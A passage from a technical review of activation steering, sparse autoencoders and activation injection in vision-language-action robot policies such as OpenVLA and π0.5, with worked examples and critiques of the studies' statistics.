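The results are more encouraging on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s but succeeded in only 14.9% of rollouts. Feedback should improve this trade-off between speed and success, so CTRL-STEER may work when the chosen neurons have a suitable effect on the arm.

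Other recent methods also adjust steering during a rollout. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) uses the recent history of a single sparse-autoencoder feature to determine when and how strongly to intervene, and reports a relative improvement in success of about 10%. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad et al., 2026) uses feedback to make world action models less sensitive to changes in the camera and gripper.

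### Can one forward pass compute speed?

Babu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using feedback. OpenVLA computes each action from the current observation alone, but speed depends on how the arm moves over several time steps. They argue that a single forward pass therefore can't compute speed, and that a neuron that correlates with speed doesn't necessarily control it.

But each OpenVLA action is a displacement. If the robot takes a time $\Delta t$ to carry it out, the commanded speed is

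$$v = \frac{\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 + \Delta z^2}}{\Delta t}$$

A policy that outputs displacements at a fixed rate sets a speed with every action. At 20 actions a second, a displacement of (3, 4, 0) millimetres is 5 mm long and corresponds to a speed of 10 cm/s. Doubling all three numbers doubles the speed and leaves the direction unchanged. OpenVLA generates one number at a time, so it needs three passes to produce all three. When Buurmeijer and colleagues changed the vertical displacement by pushing the activations at a single layer, they also changed the commanded vertical speed.

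The argument does hold for quantities that depend on the past. A single image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so a policy without memory or speed readings can't compute how much the next command will accelerate it. A policy that produces action chunks can still determine the acceleration within a chunk. If one call outputs successive displacements of 5 and 7 mm at 20 actions a second, the commanded speed rises from 10 to 14 cm/s in a twentieth of a second.

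There are better reasons to use feedback. Motors don't follow commands exactly, and the same edit can have different effects in different states. Moving faster can also make the loop unstable. For the robot on a line, doubling every command raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.4, and the robot starts to oscillate at gains above 0.25 when its readings are one step late. A controller that measures the motion could detect the oscillation and reduce the speed, but it could do this by changing the final command, without editing any neurons.

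### When prompts and output filters are enough

Buurmeijer and colleagues made this comparison for height. They required π0.5 to lift objects by less than 10 cm, or by more than 20 cm, while carrying them. Their internal controller satisfied these limits far more often than the unsteered policy and kept task success high. But so did clipping, which changes the command just before the robot executes it. If the current lift is $h$ and the limit is $H$, clipping replaces the vertical command with

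$$\Delta z \leftarrow \min(\Delta z,\ H - h)$$

If the arm is at 9 cm and the limit is 10 cm, the filter reduces a command to rise 3 cm to 1 cm. The lower limit needed a margin of 4 cm, because the arm can rise only a little per step and has to start early. A filter can enforce a speed limit just as simply, by shortening any displacement that is too long. For quantities like these, internal steering has no clear advantage, and a filter controls the command directly, unlike a probe. Buurmeijer and colleagues recommend combining their method with such filters where safety matters.

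Rejection sampling did poorly on the same limits. It draws several action chunks from different noise and executes one that satisfies the limit, or the closest one if none does. Even with 100 chunks per call, fewer than 10% of rollouts met either limit, and computing time rose by 583%. This would be expected if the policy rarely generates a suitable movement. If each chunk has a 1% chance of being suitable, 63% of calls with 100 chunks will include at least one suitable chunk. But the robot needs one in every call, and the chance of getting one in each of five consecutive calls is about 10%.

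Prompting is easy, but its results vary. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect on Häon and colleagues' robot than clamping neurons, while naming a colour had more effect on Jin and colleagues' robot. The training data probably explain much of this difference. Jin and colleagues' policy had to follow instructions that named red or yellow chips. Häon and colleagues deliberately left height and speed out of their instructions, so their policy had no examples linking the added words to a movement.

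Some policies learn to make little use of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy on images alone, and it succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. *ReSteer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning π0.5 on examples of switching between tasks improved its response to new instructions by 8.8%. Fine-tuning may be simpler than steering for anyone who can retrain the policy.

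The case for access to a policy's activations is strongest for choices such as where to hold a mug. Limits on the arm's coordinates can't make the robot grasp the handle rather than the rim unless another system first locates the handle in the image. The policy's backbone already processes that image, and a few dozen labelled rollouts can be enough to train a probe on its activations.

In a direct comparison, internal steering also achieved higher average task success than selecting among a policy's outputs. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered π0.5's action expert along directions that separate successful from failed rollouts. On 15 altered LIBERO tasks, this raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering along a random direction left it at 44.0%. The output-side alternative, generating 16 action chunks and having a classifier pick the most promising, reached 58.6%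 and took about eight times as long per call, but it did better than steering on 7 of the 15 tasks. Both methods needed successful and failed rollouts from each task, and steering also needed trial runs to choose its strength and sometimes its sign. A related method, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), filters activations towards a subspace associated with success.

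Selecting among candidates might therefore have worked on the coffee mug, though Buurmeijer and colleagues did not try it there. The unsteered robot already grasped the handle in 14% of rollouts. If the grasp depended only on the noise, 20 candidates would include a handle grasp 95% of the time, and the robot could execute that one. The method would still need a way to recognize the right candidate before the gripper reached the mug. If the mug's position determined the grasp instead, all 20 candidates would grasp the same part, and only an intervention that changes which part the policy targets would help. Running the policy repeatedly from one fixed starting position, with new noise each time, would show which explanation is correct.

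## Sparse features in vision-language-action models

The steering methods above start from something the researcher picks, such as a word, a height or a part of a mug. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead supplies a few thousand candidate features, and the researcher has to work out what each one responds to.

### Training on robot activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on eight layers of π0.5 (four in the backbone and four in the action expert) and five layers of OpenVLA. For π0.5, they recorded activations on 1,693 demonstrations from LIBERO and 2,000 from DROID. At each time step, they averaged a layer's vectors over all positions to get a single vector $x$, which has 2,048 dimensions in the backbone.

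The SAE first subtracts a learned offset and the vector's own mean, then scales the result to length 1. The encoder turns this normalized vector $\tilde x$ into a sparse code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde x)\big), \qquad \hat{\tilde x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Undoing the normalization gives $\hat x$. In the backbone, TopK keeps 100 of the 2,048 scores, and ReLU removes any negative ones.

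To illustrate the selection, let a dictionary contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (3.2, 3.6). If the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the activation, the scores are 3.2, 3.6 and 4.8. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the third direction, and the reconstruction is 4.8 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). This represents the activation with one score instead of two coordinates, with a squared error of less than 1% of the activation's squared length.

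Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a smaller second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{C} + \frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{\lVert \tilde e - \hat e_{\text{dead}} \rVert^2}{C}$$

The constant $C$ sets the scale, and $\tilde e$ is the error left over in the normalized vector. The second term trains dead features, which have not turned on for 500 training steps, to reconstruct that error as $\hat e_{\text{dead}}$. Without it, they would get no training signal and stay dead. Dictionaries for language models usually have several times more features than the activation has dimensions, but when Swann and colleagues tried this on robot data, many more features died, so they settled on one feature per dimension.

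### Reading a feature from its time course

Researchers usually name a language model's feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For robot policies, Swann and colleagues plot a feature's strength over a rollout next to the camera images. They call the feature interpretable if its rises and falls consistently match a recognizable event or visual state, both within and across rollouts.

One feature in layer 5 of the LIBERO model's backbone turns on when the gripper grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. It turns on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another feature is active while the arm carries the object and gets stronger as the object nears its destination. A third turns on just before the grasp, when the gripper is above the object. In the DROID model, a feature that marks the transitions between stages turned on 16 times in a demonstration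 with eight bottles.

To estimate how common such features are, the researchers drew 20 features at random from each of six SAEs and judged 95 of the 120 interpretable (79%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 85%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not errors of judgment. The researchers don't report a comparable rate for random directions in the same activations. That comparison matters because most things in a rollout change slowly, and a slowly changing signal will often line up with some event. The criterion is also broad, since a feature that is active throughout one kitchen scene and nowhere else counts as interpretable.

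Seven SAEs with different random starting weights found similar top features in the same LIBERO episode, which is some evidence that the features are not accidents of training. Swann and colleagues still caution on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single human concept.

### General and memorized features

A feature for grasping should be useful in many scenes, whereas one tied to a particular kitchen may help the policy only there. Swann and colleagues tried to tell the two apart without running the robot. Let $E$ be the set of all recorded episodes and $E^+$ those in which a feature is active. In episode $e$, which lasts $T_e$ steps, the feature turns on $o_e$ times and stays on for an average of $r_e$ steps. Then

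$$c = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}, \qquad \bar o = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+} o_e, \qquad \bar\ell = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+} \frac{r_e}{T_e}$$

are its episode coverage, mean onset count and relative run length. In a 160-step episode, a grasp feature with two bursts of ten steps has an onset count of 2 and a relative run length of 0.06. A feature that recognizes the scene might turn on once and stay on for 152 steps, which gives 1 and 0.95. A fourth measure, $\bar a$, is the feature's peak activation, averaged over the episodes in $E^+$.

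The researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic regression to the four measures. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general came out as

$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. They then applied the classifiers to every feature:

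| Policy and recordings | Features at one backbone layer | General | Memorized | Memorized, all backbone layers studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 2,044 | 32 | 98.43% | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | 2,046 | 104 | 94.92% | 89.19% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 1,775 | 8 | 99.55% | 99.55% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small datasets favours memorization and that more varied data produces more general features. The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest. The LIBERO classifier got all 30 labelled features right in leave-one-out cross-validation, but that result is compatible with an error rate of 11%. Across all 2,044 features, that rate would mean about 225 errors, seven times the number of features the classifier called general. The 30 were also easy cases, because the researchers had left out any feature whose interpretation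 was ambiguous.

The formula can also label general features as memorized. If a feature turns on briefly, exactly once, in every LIBERO episode, then $\bar o = c = 1$. With a small peak activation, $P$ is about 0.38, so the classifier labels the feature memorized even though it appears in every episode. Swann and colleagues found a real example, a feature for the arm's starting position that is active early in 73% of episodes, regardless of scene or task. They also found a DROID feature for grasping many kinds of lids, which the classifier did not label general because few demonstrations involve lids. They expect their figures to understate the number of general features.

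DROID has its own classifier with different weights, which would give the hypothetical once-per-episode feature a score of about 0.79 and count it as general. Part of the gap between LIBERO and DROID may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the policies. Applying the same classifier to both sets of features would show how much. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares VLAs with world action models, keeps the four measures, adds three more, and fits a new classifier for each dataset.

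The researchers also followed π0.5 through fine-tuning on DROID. The features' median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a training method that keeps the action expert's errors from altering the backbone. The researchers describe these shifts as subtle and the evidence as weak.

Even a perfect classifier would count features without measuring how much the policy depends on them. A policy could have 2,000 features for particular scenes and still depend mostly on the 32 for grasping, carrying and placing.

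### An arm that hovers

Swann and colleagues tested two of the general features by steering π0.5 in closed loop. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every position of backbone layer 5, starting at the tenth time step. They tried each feature on three LIBERO tasks.

With the pre-grasp feature held on, the arm went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. With the carrying feature held on, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in the soup can task it pushed the basket out of the way. Both results make sense if the features represent the stage of the task, because the policy would keep aligning the gripper in the first case and behave as if it already held the object in the second.

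Testing each feature on three tasks is enough to show that the effect is not limited to one scene. However, the paper describes these rollouts without giving success counts or comparing them with rollouts that steer other features at the same strength. That comparison would be useful because random features also moved the gripper, most of all in the first layer of the action expert. Many features with a clear time course had weak or unpredictable effects when steered, so a feature that is easy to label is not necessarily useful for steering. These tests were all in simulation, but Grant and colleagues say the work, which has since appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning, also steered a real DROID arm's choice of object when the instruction was empty.

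Khan, Boskov and colleagues used an SAE to steer a VLA in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025). The SAE was trained on text, according to Grant and colleagues, and it was used to steer the gripper of a model called Magma in simulation. According to Jin and colleagues, the steering directions were derived from pairs of inputs that called for different actions. Such an edit can change many features at once, so its effect is weak evidence about what any single feature does. Swann and colleagues note that the study did not examine whether the features were interpretable.

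### Averaging and writing back

Swann and colleagues averaged over positions to read features, but they never put a reconstruction back into the policy. Grant and colleagues did, using SAEs on the 50 action positions of π0.5's expert. Their SAEs processed either one position at a time or an average that they then copied to all 50. The averaged version failed, cutting success from 89.9% to 3.3% despite an $R^2$ above 0.95.

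The high $R^2$ makes more sense if it measures how well the SAE reconstructs the average, which is what it was trained on. Suppose an action chunk moves the arm forward for 25 steps and back for 25, with activations of $+v$ at the forward steps and $-v$ at the backward steps, so that they average to zero. An SAE can reconstruct that average perfectly, but the policy then receives the same vector at every position and can no longer produce a movement that changes direction.

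Other policies seem to tolerate averaging much better:

| Policy (part edited) | No SAE | One position at a time | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action generator) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Grant and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. They say the action positions carry distinct information in π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT but nearly the same information in the other three models.

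The way the reconstruction goes back into the policy matters as well. The simplest method replaces the activation with $\hat x$ and discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. A residual write-back keeps the original activation and adds only the change caused by editing the code from $z$ to $z'$:

$$x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

In one matched test per model with averaged SAEs, switching from replacement to a residual write-back raised success from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. Nobody has reported the same test for π0.5. The residual method is therefore better for edits, but the improvement doesn't show that the SAE has captured what the policy needs, because the method keeps the original activation.

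These tests also cast doubt on the table's rows for X-VLA and GR00T. The paper states that all the averaged results used replacement, but replacement gave only 3.3% and 2.0% in the single tests on these models, far below the table's 80.4% and 82.6%. The paper's introduction also says that both models tolerate averaging only with a residual write-back. If the two rows used a residual write-back, the table compares write-back methods as well as architectures.

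Position matters for X-VLA, at least when the signal is an instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added back the difference that the real instruction makes to the activations. The robot completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 rollouts when that difference passed through an SAE for single positions, but in only 2 of 90 with an averaged SAE and an averaged difference.

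In π0.5's backbone, averaging activations across positions reduced success on LIBERO-Object to zero at layers 0 to 12, but left it at 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues suggest that averaging does less damage in late layers because activations there vary little between positions. Another reason may be that edits to late backbone layers reach few of the action expert's layers.

They also trained an SAE to give successive time steps similar codes, on the theory that concepts persist over time. The similarity between neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to almost 1, but all five policies succeeded less often than with the ordinary single-position SAE. Successive steps of a grasp look much alike, and the policy appears to depend on the small differences between them.

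### Why OpenVLA breaks

The original OpenVLA is more fragile than any policy in the table. When Grant and colleagues inserted SAEs with an $R^2$ of 0.87 to 0.96, success was 0% at every layer except the last. Jin and colleagues' SAE at layer 16 explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot also never succeeded. With their SAE at the last layer, it succeeded in 34.8% of rollouts, against 68.0% without an SAE. On π0.5, success stayed above 95% with their SAEs at every layer tested.

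Both groups blame the discrete action tokens. OpenVLA picks the highest-scoring of 256 bins for each number in an action, so a small error in the activation can change the choice, and errors build up over the action's seven tokens. OpenVLA-OFT has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone but outputs continuous actions, and it keeps most of its success rate with an SAE inserted, so model size is not the problem.

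An error of one bin changes the command by only 0.4% of its range, so the damage must come from larger jumps. These are possible because the network scores the bins as separate tokens, and two distant bins can have nearly equal scores. In closed loop, Jin and colleagues observed that the failed policy usually outputs actions close to zero, so the camera image stays the same and the policy outputs the same actions again.

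Explained variance can also hide a large loss. If one component of an activation has a variance of 999 and all the others together have a variance of 1, an SAE that keeps only the first explains 99.9% of the total variance. Large transformers often have a few components that are much larger than the rest, which may partly explain the result at layer 16.

### Scoring features against events

Swann and colleagues start from a feature's activity and look for an event that fits, whereas Jin and colleagues first define the events from the gripper's movement alone. For each rollout, they find the fewest moments needed to approximate the gripper's path closely with straight lines between its positions at those moments. These moments tend to fall where the movement changes, such as at a grasp or a release. Jin and colleagues then group the moments by camera image, robot state and progress through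 the task, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of a task's rollouts.

It then compares each feature's activity around an event with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. Subtracting the feature's average within the window ensures that only the shape counts. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by their average activity near events and over the whole task, and drew others at random. They set the top features of each ranking to zero, one at a time, using the residual write-back:

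| Policy (part edited) | Unedited | Event shape | Active near events | Active over whole task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94–96% | 95–97% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15% | 0% | 0% | 73–96% |

The event ranking clearly helps on OpenVLA. Removing the features it finds lowers performance by 19 points on average, and nearly all of that loss comes from the top three. These features mattered about as much for other tasks in the same suite as for the task in which they scored well. This does not fit well with a dictionary in which 99.55% of features are memorized, unless the few shared features account for much of the effect.

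In π0.5's action expert, the policy fails without the top features from any ranking, so selecting features by their match to an event has no added effect. The features there may not be very sparse. At layer 5, only 14.8% of the 1,024 features (about 150) ever turn on, and 64 are active at a time. The average live feature is therefore on more than 40% of the time, and removing a strong one greatly changes almost every activation. Jin and colleagues accordingly interpret the policy's collapse as broad sensitivity rather than as evidence about particular events. Grant and colleagues also found the expert fragile. In most of its layers, at least 40% of their single-feature deletions lowered success by 50 points or more.

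Scaling a feature can disrupt behaviour less than deleting it. Jin and colleagues multiplied individual expert features by 1.5 in two bowl-lifting tasks. Scaling one feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm and scaling another raised it by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 50 rollouts. These were the best of 12 features screened, and the 6.1 cm feature came from the random sample, not from the rankings. On a real arm, weakening selected features in the expert's last layer left the gripper farther from the chips whose colour the instruction named. The researchers leave it to future work to reliably control which colour the arm approaches.

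The method identifies events only from the gripper's path, so it will miss any that leave the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

### More than one direction per concept

Some of the variables a robot policy represents are continuous. Suppose a policy stores the gripper's heading $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. If an SAE has eight evenly spaced directions and only one is active at a time, the closest direction can be up to 22.5 degrees from the heading, and at that angle the reconstruction loses 15% of the vector's squared length. Sixteen directions reduce the worst loss to 4%, but the heading is then spread over 16 features, and nothing in the SAE marks them as related.

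*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each direction with a small block of directions:

$$\hat x = \sum_{g} z_g D_g, \qquad z_g \in \mathbb{R}^3$$

Here $D_g$ holds three directions, and the encoder keeps the blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. That length measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position of $z_g$ within the block can represent the heading, or how far the gripper is open. With one direction per block, the method is an ordinary SAE.

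The study trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a model that groups numbers into blocks of three on the same data, about 52 million activations per layer, without averaging over positions. To give both the same budget, it kept 63 single features for the SAE and 21 blocks for the other model. In MolmoAct2, one block followed the gripper as it opened and closed, with the two fingers forming the arms of an X. The SAE split this into one feature for each side. In π0.5, a block varied with the gripper's position in space, although the policy receives only joint angles.

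To compare how well the two can steer MolmoAct2, the researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the model to pick up one, and looked for the fewest features that would redirect it to the other. Replacing the full activations shifts the first action chunk, and the effect below is the share of that shift that the selected features reproduced on inputs not used in the search.

| Where the edit was made | Blocks needed | SAE features needed | Effect with blocks | Effect with SAE |
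|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction (layer 3) | 2.15 | 3.50 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Image patches (layer 7) | 20.40 | 36.25 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Position that outputs the action (layer 23) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Each block contains three numbers, so the edit to the noun takes about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with the SAE. The SAE also needs fewer numbers in the other rows. The advantage of blocks is that a person has fewer things to find and name.

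The closed-loop test favours blocks more clearly. The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a basket, while a fixed edit to the noun was meant to redirect it to another object. It put the second object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE features. Each method's 60 trials cover only six edits, and the SAE's worst edit, from a towel to a computer mouse, succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. The other two kinds of edit have been tested only in open loop, because the image patches to change would move as the robot moves.

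The same study used a block to trace a behaviour to its training data. One block in π0.5 was active when the robot recovered from a missed grasp, and the researchers located the stretches of DROID where it was strongly active. They then fine-tuned a new policy without training it on the actions in those stretches, which made up 1.38% of the total. When someone closed the gripper before a grasp, the new policy took about 13 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3 seconds for a policy trained on everything and 4 seconds for one trained with random stretches omitted. (The paper's text gives 14 and 2 seconds for the first two.) The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Its activations weren't edited while the robot ran, so the longer delay can't be a side effect of pushing them to unusual values.

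## Whether the robot follows the instruction or replays a trajectory

A VLA that succeeds at a task may have found the object named in the instruction and reached for it, or it may have recognized a familiar scene and repeated the movement that went with it in training. Success rates on the LIBERO benchmark barely distinguish the two, because the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks, with only slightly different starting positions.

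### Reaching for an object that isn't there

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed these test scenes one part at a time. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stands. The arm moved almost as before when the instruction was a string of random letters.

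These are single examples, but the success rates show the same pattern. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at roughly 0.4 units. The paper doesn't define the unit. LIBERO's simulator normally uses metres, which would make 0.2 units 20 cm, but the paper also describes failures after small offsets.

A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found smaller drops in success. It tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, such as a new camera angle, different lighting or a rephrased instruction. Changes to the layout of objects lowered success by 15 to 61 percentage points. π0 fell from 94.2% to 70.4%, not to zero. The drop was smaller partly because "layout" covers both moving the target and adding other objects to the table, and added objects hardly affected π0. If the two kinds of test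 were equally common and added objects had no effect, π0 would have succeeded in about 47% of the tests with a moved target.

Policies have also improved on this benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% across all seven kinds of change. But *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces a third variant, LIBERO-Gen, and again finds high-scoring policies that ignore changes in meaning and fail after trivial changes to the scene.

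### Rules that fit the same demonstrations

The robot on a line shows why training permits this. Let $p$ be the position of the object and $p_0$ its usual position. A policy could follow any of these rules:

$$a_t = -k(x_t - p), \qquad a_t = -k(x_t - p_0), \qquad a_t = a_t^{\text{recorded}}$$

If the object is at $p_0$ and the arm starts from the same place in every demonstration, all the rules produce the same commands and have the same training error. They differ only when something moves:

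| Rule | Object moved by 5 cm | Arm starts 5 cm away from its usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the object | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Go to the usual place | Misses by 5 cm | Succeeds |
| Repeat the recorded commands | Misses by 5 cm | Misses by 5 cm |

As with the brake light, a policy can fit the training data by relying on the wrong cue, in this case the scene. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy that picks its actions from the scene alone fits the data as well as one that uses the instruction.

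Fei and colleagues' other tests help a little to separate the rules. Changing the arm's starting pose reduced π0's success rate to 6.6%, which fits a policy that repeats commands better than one that moves to a stored destination, though an unfamiliar pose could also confuse a policy that follows neither rule. When they replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to almost zero, so the policies need the images at least to recognize the scene. With only the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, which suggests that the close-up view helps to guide the grasp.

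### Transplanting one task into another

To test whether the robot follows the instruction or replays a trajectory, Grant and colleagues injected activations from one task (the source, A) into a rollout of another (the destination, B). In π0.5, they overwrote the outputs of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17) at every call.

To decide which task the robot was doing, they compared the direction of its actions with an ordinary rollout of each task:

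$$\Delta = \cos(a^{\text{injected}}, a^A) - \cos(a^{\text{injected}}, a^B)$$

A rollout counts as source-like if $\Delta > 0.05$ and destination-like if $\Delta < -0.05$. Rollouts in between are near-ties. The override rate is the share of rollouts that are source-like, excluding near-ties. The tie-inclusive override rate is the share of all rollouts with $\Delta > 0$.

| Policy | Override rate | Tie-inclusive rate |
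|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Excluding near-ties matters for OpenVLA-OFT, where they made up about a fifth of the rollouts, but it can't explain the gap for GR00T, where they made up only 5.6%. The lower GR00T figure uses gripper velocity instead of the commanded action, so the two columns don't measure the same thing. The same choice changes X-VLA's tie-inclusive rate from 39.5% by action to 52.8% by gripper velocity.

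When Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, the tie-inclusive rate was 45.5% over 200 rollouts, even though the movements resembled neither task, with average cosines of 0.01 and 0.02. A rate near 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the robots performed the source task, and SmolVLA's 52.1% is no evidence of a transplanted movement. The intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, because it replaced only what each layer's feed-forward part added to the residual stream.

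Even a high override rate is weak evidence that the robot performs the task. Injecting the source activations in shuffled order still gave a rate of 87.0% on π0.5, although a robot that does the steps of a task in random order will rarely finish it. The rate mostly measures the general direction of movement. When compared by the shape of the gripper's whole path, 87.0% of a smaller set of ordinary injections were closer to the source, against 98.5% by cosine.

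### How much of the replay is built in

Once the output of layer 17 has been overwritten, nothing that π0.5 computes from the current scene reaches the action. Only the fixed output matrix comes after that layer. The velocities $v^A$ in the flow-matching steps are then those of the source rollout, whatever the cameras show. If the source run began from noise $\varepsilon_A$ and the injected run begins from $\varepsilon_B$, the results are

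$$A_{\text{source}} = \varepsilon_A + \sum \delta\, v^A, \qquad A_{\text{injected}} = \varepsilon_B + \sum \delta\, v^A = A_{\text{source}} + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, where injection with the source's noise reproduced the source action exactly. With new noise, the error was 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, for an action of length 1.03. Their main simulation runs used new noise, but the use of cosine similarity can explain the 99.6% result. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random error of length 2.18 is nearly at right angles to the source action, so the resulting action still has a cosine of about 0.43 with the source action. Its cosine with an action from an unrelated task will usually be lower.

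A policy that tracked every object perfectly would give the same result, because the injection cuts off the information it would use for tracking. The same problem arises in OpenVLA-OFT at any layer. All the model's information about the scene passes through a single stack, so overwriting every position at one layer determines everything computed after it.

The random vectors show that the effect depends on the content of the injected activations and not just on their size, but the same would be true of replay. Replay would also explain the result of an experiment on training data. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations and found an override in 54 of 54 rollouts each time. They conclude that the amount of data makes no difference to the binding between movements and coordinates. But if the intervention replays the source commands in any competent policy,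 the experiment couldn't have detected a difference.

Partial injection leaves some of the live activity in place and is more informative. Grant and colleagues mixed the two at both layers:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{source}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, 4 of 35 rollouts were source-like, and the robot still completed the destination task in 19. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 34 were source-like, and the robot completed the destination task in 3. The paper interprets this as a graded bias rather than a switch. The results also fit a simple weighted average of two sets of commands. The mixing happens twice, so if layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives, the live share at the output is about $(1-\alpha)^2$. That share falls from 56% at $\alpha = 0.25$ to 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the live commands go from the majority to the minority.

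### The moved block

The experiment on the UR10e arm used a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. Injection redirected the arm in all 26 rollouts in one direction but in only 18 of 26 in the other, which involved a soft toy that was hard to grip. Even in the failures, the arm began by reaching for the toy. These runs reused the noise from the source run because, with new noise, the arm followed the source task only weakly and moved the gripper too far.

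Then the researchers moved the source object by 10 to 15 cm and repeated the injection. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old coordinates. If nothing was there, the gripper closed on empty air. If two blocks had changed places, the robot stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's motor programs are bound to positions in the workspace. The 50 trials rule out the possibility that the injected activations encode something like "grasp the red block" while the rest of the network locates the block. But very little of the network remained to locate it. Replaying recorded motor commands without any camera input would also have sent the robot to the old coordinates in all 50 trials.

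Without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new place when given the source task's instruction. So on this arm the intact policy does take account of where the object is, and the injection removed that ability. Grant and colleagues accept that the injected program causes the locking to coordinates. They also report that after the injected sequence ended, the arm repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their trained coordinates. This hints that the live policy also ties some movements to fixed coordinates, though by then the arm was in a situation that no demonstration covered.

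Injecting at an earlier layer would be a better test. If the researchers overwrote only layer 5 of the expert, the 12 layers after it could still read the block's new position from the backbone. If the arm still went to the old coordinates, that would show that these later layers don't correct the movement. The researchers could also inject for only the first call or two and see whether the arm then changes course.

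Unedited policies provide better evidence of binding to coordinates. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed in all 25 rollouts from one range of random seeds but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 from the neighbouring ranges. The seeds determine the layout, so the failures seem to depend on particular object positions. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed on all 25, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23, so the layout did not make the task impossible.

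### Empty and wrong instructions

With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts on one LIBERO suite, while SmolVLA's success rate fell to 0.0%. The suite matters as much as the policy:

| Suite | π0.5, correct instruction | π0.5, empty | X-VLA, correct instruction | X-VLA, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
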